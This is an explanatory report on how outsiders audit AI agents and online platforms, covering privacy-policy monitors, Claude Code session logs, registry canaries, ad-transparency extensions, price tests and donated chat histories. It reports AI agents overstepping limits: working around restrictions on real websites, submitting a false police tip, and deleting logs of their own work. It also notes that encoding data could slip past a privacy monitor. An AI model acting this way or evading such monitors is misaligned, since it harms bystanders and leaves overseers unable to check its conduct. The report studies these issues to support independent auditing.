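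The researchers ran each test three times and took the majority answer. For a single yes-or-no question, this leaves a lot of room for luck. If an assistant wrongly answers yes 30% of the time, it will do so in at least two of three runs about 22% of the time:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.216

Luck is much less likely to explain the results for Monica and Sider, which got all five attributes right and suggested horses in both tabs. The negative results are less reliable, because an operator can keep a profile and use it for something other than answers. The researchers deleted data between runs but could not confirm that the makers' servers had erased it, so an earlier test might have affected a later one.

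The study covered only extensions. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* notes that AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet came out after the study ended, and argues that the same principles apply to them because they need the same page data. This is a plausible inference rather than a measurement. AI browsers are also harder to test independently. When Chrome runs another company's extension, Chrome labels the requests and decides which certificates to trust. In an AI browser, the company being examined controls both the labels and the certificate decisions.

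### Checking an agent against its privacy policy

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) is a tool that monitors an AI agent as it works and alerts the user when an action appears to break the operator's privacy policy. It works with agents whose controlling program runs on the user's computer, even if the model and the tools it calls are online services. It plugs into common frameworks for building agents, such as Microsoft's AutoGen.

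AudAgent first turns the policy into rules. Several language models read the document separately. For each type of data, they list how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps a rule if enough of the models agree on it. Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence this agreement should give. Suppose each of M models judges correctly with probability α, independently of the others, and m of them vote for a rule. The probability that the rule really is in the policy is then:

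1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

With four models that are right 80% of the time, three votes in favour give a probability of 0.94.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that different models may share training data and make the same mistakes. According to a formula given by Ghanem and Al-Bander, n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers, so four models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6. They also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. The figure of 0.94 is probably too high for real models.

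While the agent runs, Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft, searches the agent's incoming and outgoing text for items such as names and email addresses. Presidio works on the user's device, so this step sends nothing to another company. AudAgent then records where each item came from, whether the task later used it, which outside service received it and how long it stayed in use. It compares these records with the rules in real time. It uses a map of categories to match specific items, such as an email address, to the broader terms that a policy is likely to use, such as "contact information".

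In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user gives an agent an email address and the agent sends a welcome message through Gmail. AudAgent records that the user supplied the address directly, that it was relevant to the task, that Gmail received it and that the agent retained it for three seconds.

AudAgent's main limitation is that it cannot detect an operator that breaks its promises on its own servers. It measures retention from an item's first appearance in the agent's activity to its last, so the figure would still be three seconds if Gmail or the model's operator kept the address for ten years. Zheng and colleagues assume that model providers and outside services follow the agent's protocol, so the tool looks for an agent that shares too much.

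Purposes are also hard to check. Policies use phrases such as "to provide and improve our services", which cover almost any use, so AudAgent only checks whether an item appears again later in the task. An agent might also avoid detection by encoding a file or spelling out a number in words, because Presidio relies on text patterns and on software trained to recognise names, although Zheng and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, an agent that passes the checks has committed no violation.

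Zheng and colleagues tested AudAgent on agents built with common frameworks and report that it identified potential violations as they happened. Their most useful finding was that many policies contained no explicit safeguards for sensitive data such as social security numbers, and that agents powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to process these numbers through outside tools. A tool that enforced only the written policy could have allowed this. AudAgent therefore blocks these transfers even if the policy allows them, and users can add their own rules in plain language.

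### What the Claude Code logs showed

In April 2026, a customer's log files were central to a dispute over whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained in issue 42796 of Claude Code's public GitHub repository. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the GitHub account that filed the issue to Laurenzo. Her complaint was based on an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. The logs belonged to another developer, benvanik (2026), who published the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and said that Claude had written it from the data.

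The main measure was the number of files Claude read per edit. An agent that reads the surrounding code first is less likely to break something. The ratio fell from 6.6 in the period from January 30 to February 12 to 2.0 in the period from March 8 to 23. Between the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the developer's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

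These counts are good evidence that the agent worked differently in March, because each tool call left an entry when it ran. They are weaker evidence that the model got worse, because the developer's work changed too. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The baseline was also small. It had only about 1,160 edits, since the 72 made without a prior read were 6.2% of the total, while the later period had about 14,900. A longer baseline was not available because Claude had deleted the developer's January logs.

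Some of the report's other figures are unreliable. It counts 173 occasions after March 8 on which a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. But the developer wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so there may be no earlier cases only because the script did not exist yet. The report also lists 1,498 requests to Anthropic's servers in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise. But it lists 5,608 user prompts for February, and a prompt normally triggers at least one request, so most of that month's requests are probably missing.

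The report attributed the decline to shorter reasoning. Claude can write out its reasoning, or "thinking", before it acts. The logs had included this text, but it disappeared between March 5 and March 12. Anthropic replied that the hidden text had confounded the measure of thinking.

The report had tried to get around this problem by estimating the length of each block of thinking from its signature, a string of encrypted characters attached to the block. In the 7,146 blocks that still had text, the lengths of the text and the signature had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by late February, and stayed near 600 after the text disappeared.

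Anthropic's objection is weaker for late February, when the logs still contained all of the text. But that text may never have been a full record of the reasoning. McCanna writes in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that Anthropic's API returns a summary, while the signature holds the reasoning in encrypted form that only Anthropic can decrypt. A shorter summary could mean less reasoning or a terser summary, and a shorter signature could reflect a change of format. Anthropic controls both the summary and the signature, so the user cannot tell whether the amount of reasoning changed.

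The developer used a proxy to inspect the responses from Anthropic's servers and found that they no longer contained any thinking text. The text was therefore missing from the log because the program on his computer wasn't receiving it, not because the program was leaving it out.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

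- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. A message in the program explained the change. Anthropic reversed it on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning from a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program do this on every later turn instead of once, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
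- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Further tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public. A customer's logs have an advantage over internal testing because they record the version the customer actually runs, on real work with its interruptions. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible.

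The three changes do not account for most of what the logs showed, however. The weekly figures put the largest part of the decline before any of them:

| Weeks starting (2026) | Files read per edit | Events in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | None |
| February 2 and 9 | 6.3, 5.2 | Release of the Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code, some time in February |
| February 16 and 23 | 2.8, 3.2 | None of the three changes |
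| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort from March 4 |
| March 9 and 16 | 2.2, 1.7 | Lower default effort still in place |
| March 23 and 30 | 2.0, 1.6 | Bug from March 26 |
| April 6 onwards | No data | Reversal of the first two changes; new instruction from April 16 to 20 |

Lower effort and the move to many parallel sessions may each explain part of the further decline in March, but neither can explain the drop in mid-February. The bug could have affected only the last week of data, and the instruction came after the data ended. The earlier drop may have come from Opus 4.6, if it tends to read less than the model before it, or from the normal course of a project, in which an agent reads a lot of code at the start and writes more later. The ratio was already falling steeply during the supposedly good period, which fits the second explanation. Sorting the sessions by model and type of task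 would help to separate the two, but the report sorted them only by date.

In a blog post of April 24, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second relies on Anthropic's account, which does not explain the February decline.

An executive quoted by LeadDev noted that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem. In the meantime, according to Fortune (2026), some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's relations with AMD recovered. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the two companies announced a partnership under which AMD would use Claude across its software development and engineering teams.

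### Who writes the record

Claude Code's logs were useful partly because Anthropic also wanted to find the fault. Anthropic's software writes the logs, and the disappearance of the thinking text shows that the company can change what they contain. The missing January files point to a second weakness, since an agent with permission to delete files can delete the record of its own work.

The user's operating system can keep a record separate from the agent's own transcript. Programs must go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, and it can log each request. Suppose an agent's transcript lists 40 file reads and three connections, while the operating system's log for the same period lists 46 reads and five connections. The user then has eight extra events to examine. Some will be harmless, such as the agent's program loading its settings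 or checking for updates, but an operator who wanted to hide an action would have to disguise it as one of these routine events.

An operating system's log can show that an agent opened a folder of tax documents, but not whether the task called for it, so the user still needs the transcript to interpret the log. An agent with administrator rights could also turn off logging or erase entries. The user can prevent this by running the agent from an account without those rights, and can send a copy of the log to another device. Neither the log nor these protections help if the agent runs on the operator's virtual machine.

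Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The Claude Code analysis would score well for control because a customer produced it. But its overall grade would be 0 because the analyst was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under examination, and so shared its technology. A person could recompute the ratios with a simple script, but this would raise the grade only to 1 because the operator's software wrote the logs.

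These grades do not cover missing data. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excludes, with reasons. The Claude Code report partly met this standard. It disclosed the loss of the January logs but drew conclusions from February's request count without noting that the count was lower than the number of prompts.

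### Planted requests in an agent registry

Some records that affect an agent are on another company's server, where the agent's owner cannot read them. The owner can still test that server by sending requests whose correct answers are already known. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) applies this idea to SAGA, a system for controlling which AI agents may contact each other. Owners register their agents with a central Provider and set a contact policy for each. When one agent requests contact with another, the Provider checks the policy and, if it permits contact, issues a one-time key that the agents need to connect.

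A dishonest or hacked Provider could give a key to a forbidden agent, refuse one to a permitted agent, or ignore an owner's order to revoke an agent while confirming the revocation. In SAGA-AUD, a version of the system, owners run a few auditing agents that send the Provider test requests, which are canary actions, and check its answers. For example, an owner could forbid contact between two of their own agents and then have one ask for a key to the other. If the Provider hands over the key, it has broken the policy.

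The chance of catching a Provider depends on how often it cheats and how many canaries the owners send. If it mishandles a fraction p of requests at random, n canaries will catch it at least once with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, 300 canaries have about a 95% chance of catching the Provider cheating. The calculation fails if the Provider can recognise the auditing agents, or if it cheats only one victim who sends no canaries. Canary requests also reveal little about whether the Provider copies data, because it could sell the owners' email addresses and still answer every request correctly. An owner who registered with a unique address might find out when spam arrived there.

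In Laws and colleagues' tests, SAGA handled roughly 85% as many requests with auditing agents as without them. With monitoring of the server's logs instead, it handled about 95% as many, but the company that runs the cloud or the agent system has to do the monitoring. The strongest protection came from copying the Provider onto several machines and requiring a large share of them to agree on each decision, but that version handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests. Auditing by owners therefore reduces the number of requests handled fairly little, and it is the only one of the three methods that owners can carry out themselves.

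### People affected by someone else's agent

An agent can affect people who don't use it, and they have no transcript, proxy or operating system log to check. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during the company's tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

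In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had the tip, which ended up marked as spam, but Anthropic had the records of the agent's session. A website's owner can log every visit, but an agent's visit can look like anyone else's unless the agent identifies itself. The police depended on Anthropic to find the incident in its own records and tell them that an agent had sent the tip. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

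## Browser extensions that pool observations from many volunteers

Someone who sees a political ad can't tell from their own device whether it went to the whole country or only to pensioners in one town. Targeting shows up only as differences in what people are shown, so detecting it requires records from many of them.

Since 2017, journalists and researchers have used browser extensions to collect records of what websites show their users. A volunteer installs the extension and uses the site as usual. The extension recognises the items under study, such as ads, and copies what the page displayed. It leaves out or removes personal details and sends the rest to a shared database, where researchers can compare what different people saw.

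Pooling also helps with rare events. If a service shows an ad to one user in 1,000, a group of 300 randomly chosen users has about a 26% chance of catching it at least once:

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

A group of 16,000 would expect about 16 sightings. An ad aimed at people who never install research tools could still escape, however.

### Political ads on Facebook

The news organisation ProPublica launched the Political Ad Collector in September 2017. According to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, software sorted the collected ads into political and nonpolitical ones, and the political ads went into a public database. German reporters used the tool to show that Facebook had allowed political ads with untraceable origins. In the US, the tool also exposed supposedly political ads that were scams or contained malware.

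According to ProPublica's *Facebook Blocks Ad Transparency Tools*, the project had collected more than 100,000 political ads from more than 16,000 participants by January 2019. When a participant scrolled past an ad, the extension copied its text and picture. It then opened the ad's menu, clicked "Why am I seeing this" and copied Facebook's explanation of the targeting. This gave the project independent evidence of which ads Facebook displayed, but the volunteers could not check Facebook's explanations.

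ProPublica also used the database to check the archive of political ads that Facebook had set up as an alternative to such tools. That January, it found four groups running political ads that were missing from the archive. Facebook cancelled the ads after ProPublica asked about them. The volunteers were unrepresentative, but that did not matter here, because a single missing ad shows that an archive is incomplete.

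### How Facebook blocked the tools

The extension recognised ads by the word "Sponsored", which Facebook had to display. In 2018 Facebook added invisible letters to the page's code, so that a person still saw "Sponsored" but a program read "SpSonSsoSredS". It later put invisible "Sponsored" labels on posts from users' friends as well. Storey and colleagues had expected the legal duty to label ads to help ad blockers, but these changes made the label much harder for software to find.

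In January 2019 Facebook blocked browser extensions from collecting its explanations of how ads were targeted. Browsers mark clicks generated by scripts, unlike mouse clicks, as untrusted, and Facebook began to ignore untrusted clicks on the "Why am I seeing this" button. Facebook called this a routine update to stop extensions from exposing people's information. But ProPublica found that scripts could still like a page, play a video or click through an ad, actions that bots actually abuse. Facebook said it dealt with bots in other ways.

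The new code also notified Facebook when it detected a transparency tool. Facebook said it wanted to measure how much of the traffic came from such tools, but a company with that information could also show volunteers different ads than it shows everyone else.

Nieman Lab's *Facebook roadblocks ProPublica's ad transparency tool* (2019) notes that ProPublica's extension could still collect ads, but not the reasons for showing them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the British group Who Targets Me also lost data from similar tools. Sam Jeffers, who co-founded Who Targets Me, said Facebook defeated the group's fixes "within hours", according to Engadget's *Facebook privacy safeguards limit political transparency* (2019).

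The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, took over the extension in June 2019. It later passed to the news site Quartz and then to New York University (NYU), which renamed it Ad Observer. NYU's researchers published data on political advertising on a website called the Ad Observatory. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2020 that more than 6,500 volunteers had joined and that Facebook had demanded that the project stop collecting data. Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, later said that the project had uncovered systematic flaws in Facebook's ad archive and misinformation in political ads.

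On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and their access to its data. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research* reports that Facebook alleged Ad Observer collected information about users who had not consented. Facebook also suggested that its consent decree, a binding settlement with the FTC over earlier privacy failures, required it to act.

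Facebook had reason to worry about data collected in the name of research, and a spokesman pointed to the $5 billion fine it paid after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But Ad Observer read only what was inside the frame around an ad, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argues that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and said that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

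The FTC rejected the legal argument two days later. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook's claim about the decree was inaccurate (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He added that the decree did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (quoted in U.S. Senate, 2021, *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory*). By then a Facebook spokesman had conceded that the decree had not required the shutdown. The company's remaining justification was its terms of service, and the FTC's letter did not restore the researchers' access.

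Disabling the researchers' accounts did not stop the extension, because it ran in the volunteers' browsers. That September, a change to Facebook's page sharply reduced the data the extension collected, but the team found a fix and collection returned to normal levels, according to The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021). According to the same article, similar changes had often made Facebook harder to use for people with impaired vision. Firefox's store still listed the extension in November 2025, with 447 users.

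### Legal protection

US computer misuse law is less of a threat to these tools than it once seemed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. A volunteer's extension reads a page the service has already sent to the volunteer, so it is in a fairly strong position under that ruling.

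A company can still enforce its terms of service by closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that copying public profiles probably did not violate the computer misuse law. But later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

European law gives researchers more help. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators can also request internal data to study risks to society in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine.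 It provides access through the platform and does not expressly protect extensions that volunteers run. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, volunteers also have a right to a copy of their personal data, which they can pass on.

### Testing a platform's promises

For its Citizen Browser project, announced in 2020, The Markup paid volunteers to use Facebook through a desktop browser that recorded what the site recommended. It planned a panel of 1,200 people chosen to resemble the US population. Zuckerberg told Congress in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. In January 2021 The Markup reported that panel members were still receiving such recommendations.

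Mozilla's RegretsReporter asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching. *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes 3,362 reports from the project, which had 37,380 volunteers. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. That share is weak evidence against the recommendations, because YouTube had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. A more informative finding is that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

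A second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), tested YouTube's controls for rejecting unwanted videos. Its browser extension randomly assigned 22,722 volunteers to different controls or a comparison group, and recorded about 567 million recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "dislike" prevented only 12%. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the reports of regretted videos, though the volunteers had all chosen to install the tool.

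### The same groceries at different prices

In September 2025, three US organisations tested whether the grocery delivery service Instacart charged people different prices for the same goods. They were the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at three Safeway and two Target stores. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time and took screenshots, but bought nothing. Screenshots work in phone apps, where browser extensions cannot run.

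Four tests took place by video call. In the fifth, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., and got similar results, so differences in location are unlikely to explain them. Altogether 437 people sent in data, but only 193 submissions were complete and correct. Some of the others showed the wrong size, quantity or store.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among these, the highest price averaged 13% more than the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Washington store, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Errors in the screenshots cannot explain the pattern, because shoppers fell into groups with identical prices on every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, seven such groups covered 97% of shoppers.

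The test showed less about how Instacart sorted people. Instacart said that it assigned customers at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers found no significant link between prices and age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This fits the company's account, but with 193 people spread over five tests, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect, and they did not collect shopping history for the Safeway tests. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) points out that Instacart's patents describe pricing based on purchase history and income. Instacart replied that the patents used broad wording to keep its options open.

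Some of the campaign's figures need careful reading. Gardner and Gedye dispute Instacart's claim that most customers saw the standard price by citing a finding that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. Both could be true if the standard price was not the lowest. The 92% figure also comes from one store in Seattle. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. The estimated cost of $1,200 a year comes from applying the average variation in basket totals, about 7%, to a family's yearly grocery bill. A family would lose that much only if it was always assigned to an expensive group and would otherwise have been in a cheap one, which is unlikely under random assignment.

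The finding that prices differed did not depend on these estimates, and Instacart did not dispute it. The organisations published their findings on December 9, and on December 22 Instacart ended the retailers' price tests. It told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could still test discounts and promotions on different customers (Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing.

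Maryland then became the first US state to restrict personalised grocery pricing, with a law that took effect on October 1, 2026. Consumer Reports says Governor Wes Moore championed the law after the investigation, but considers the law full of loopholes. On October 28, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. The orders begin a market study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

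### What donated conversations have shown

Most recent studies of chatbots collect conversations through account exports rather than extensions. Users ask the operator for a copy of their history and upload it to the researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations this way from 300 people, who received $5 for them. The histories ran from December 2022 to January 2026, long enough to show how the service had changed.

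After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of ChatGPT conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions about where to take the conversation next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues call this steering, but it includes helpful offers, such as turning notes into a table, and is not evidence of hidden advertising. They used GPT-4o to label the conversations, so their analysis relied partly on OpenAI's own technology.

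An exported chat history can reveal actions by the AI system that the user would hardly notice. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined histories from 80 of the same donors and found 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory, a store of facts about the user for later conversations. In 96% of cases, they found no explicit request to remember something in the user's message. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently or written in other languages.

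OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the memory entries contained data in the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, and that 35% of donors had health information in memory. This study comes closer than any other donation study to checking an operator against its own policy.

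Other studies examined the quality of the answers. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations, including 15,555 about health, from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini, a model from a competing company, rated about one in five of the health conversations as high-risk. That share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when Gemini also received what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. For example, advice to fast may be safe for most adults but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder. Researchers would miss this risk with test questions that lacked a realistic user history.

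*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied a much more selective group, 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, a third in the introduction and 17% in the results. Either figure would be alarming for these users, but neither shows how common such conversations are among chatbot users in general, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

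### Why conversations are harder to donate than ads

Sharing a conversation exposes more than sharing an ad that a company has already shown to strangers, because the conversation contains the user's own words and often other people's secrets. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and offered $20 for chat histories, but only 237 people, or 21%, donated any. Donors chose which conversations to share, and they had to install a Chrome extension and download files, which favoured people comfortable with computers.

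Donated chats still contradicted what people reported about themselves. Only 11.8% of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation for companionship. Part of this gap arises because having a single such conversation is a much easier criterion to meet than having companionship as a main reason.

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar details from the conversation histories of 1,057 donors. They asked a language model to infer each donor's age group, gender and country from what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The model relied heavily on stereotypes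 and misclassified half of the women as men, so donors risk having false conclusions drawn about them as well as having personal details exposed.

Where the removal happens also matters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a script that removes names and email addresses on the donor's device before the upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same collection, describes automated removal as soon as the files arrive. The project may have done both, but a donor can inspect only the removal on their device. After the upload, the donor has to trust the researchers, much as a user trusts an operator.

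Anonymity can also prevent donors from withdrawing their data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, so a history could not be deleted on request. Keeping a link would have allowed deletion but made a leak more dangerous.

### Volunteers, phones and answers that never match

Self-selection does little harm when a project only needs to prove that something happens, as with the missing political ads or the different prices for eggs, but it is a serious problem when estimating how often something happens. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figure of one in five describes crowdworkers who agreed to sell their histories, and people with the most worrying conversations may have been the least willing to sell theirs.

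Exports and screenshots both cover phone use, which browser extensions miss, but they have weaknesses of their own:

| Method | Who produces the record | Covers phone apps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The volunteer's browser, from the displayed page | No | The operator can change the page's code |
| Screenshots | The volunteer | Yes | Slow, with many incomplete submissions |
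| Account export | The operator | Yes | The operator decides what the file contains |

An export is not fully independent evidence, because the operator decides what it contains. OpenAI includes ChatGPT's memory entries in the file, for example, but could leave them out. A volunteer who also runs an extension could compare the extension's copy of the conversations with the export, but this would not reveal hidden instructions that the operator had kept out of both.

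Pooled conversations are also hard to compare. The Instacart test worked because every shopper looked up the same eggs, but hardly any two chatbot users ask the same question with the same history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each new model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The newer models may have given worse advice, or people may have started to trust ChatGPT with harder questions. Longer conversations could also explain the rise, because the study scored each conversation by its most dangerous answer. If 3% of answers were high-risk, independently of one another, a conversation with ten answers would have a 26% chance of containing at least one high-risk answer.

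Volunteers could copy the Instacart design by sending a chatbot the same question at the same time. Instacart's sorting of shoppers was visible because many of them saw exactly the same set of prices. But chatbot answers seldom match word for word, even when the operator treats users alike, because they vary by chance and with each user's memory and settings.

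## Controlled comparisons that look for advertising, steering and targeted persuasion

A controlled comparison avoids most of the differences that make donated conversations hard to compare. The tester creates accounts that are as alike as possible, gives a randomly chosen half of them one different attribute, such as a lower stated income, and has them all do the same thing. Because the assignment is random, a difference in what the two halves receive comes from either the attribute or chance, and the tester can use a statistical test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. With a chatbot, the tester can also state the attribute in the question, so that two messages differ by a single sentence.

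### AdFisher's matched accounts

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) applied this method to Google's ads. Its program, AdFisher, runs many copies of Firefox, each acting as a separate user, and assigns them at random to two groups. In one experiment, one group visited websites about substance abuse while the other waited. Both groups then collected the ads on a news site. Only the browsers that had visited the substance abuse sites received ads for Watershed Rehab.

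Google's Ad Settings page displayed the interests Google had inferred about a user. The page was the same for both groups, so it did not reveal a visit that had affected the ads. It did give users some control. When one group deleted online dating from its interests, dating ads no longer topped its list.

In another experiment, AdFisher set the gender on this page to male for one group and female for the other, and both groups visited job sites. The male accounts more often received ads from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers had caused the difference. They also point out that such experiments can prove an attribute has an effect but never that it has none.

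Ads change from hour to hour, and test accounts can interfere with one another, perhaps by using up an advertiser's budget. AdFisher therefore runs the accounts in batches and compares only those running at the same time.

### How chance produces false alarms

Suppose that a tester has ten accounts with a wealthy profile and ten with a poor one, and that eight wealthy accounts and two poor ones see a special offer. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the profile makes no difference. In that case, the ten accounts that saw the offer are a random draw from the 20. There are 184,756 ways to draw ten accounts from 20, and 2,126 of them include at least eight wealthy accounts. Another 2,126 include at least eight poor ones, so the two-sided probability, or p-value, is:

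2 × 2,126 / 184,756 ≈ 0.023

This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant result. But suppose the tester checks 100 offers, each seen by ten of the 20 accounts, and none depends on the profile. About 2.3 of them would still produce a split this uneven. If the offers are independent, the probability of at least one such split is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)^100 ≈ 0.90

A tester who published only the most striking of the 100 results would usually be accusing an innocent company. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005. The split of eight to two no longer meets the threshold. A split of 16 to 4, with 20 accounts in each group, has the same proportions but does meet it, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

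AdFisher avoids most of this problem by splitting its data. It uses one part to learn which ads best distinguish the two groups, then tests that pattern on the other part. It can therefore search through many ads but needs only one test at the end.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its first tests of ads in ChatGPT, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. By late June, OpenAI was testing ads on logged-in adults with Free and Go plans in the US and Canada, according to *Advertising Will Change AI* (2026) by the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC.

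OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, explains that the company uses the current conversation to select ads. If a user has ad personalisation on, OpenAI also uses some information from their other ChatGPT activity. The company does not show ads to users on its Plus, Pro or Business plans, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

ChatGPT displays its ads below the answer, separate from the generated text, according to research cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). A user can see such an ad, but not whether advertising has affected the answer above it. Volunteers could investigate by switching ad personalisation on or off at random and sending the same questions. This would show whether the setting changes the answers, but not whether OpenAI's interest in selling ads had influenced how it trained the model, because both groups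 would be using the same model.

### Sponsored flights

A user cannot switch an operator's hidden instructions on and off, so researchers usually study their effect with assistants they have set up themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models. When the system prompt gently favoured a sponsor, most of the models recommended the sponsor's flight, even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o.

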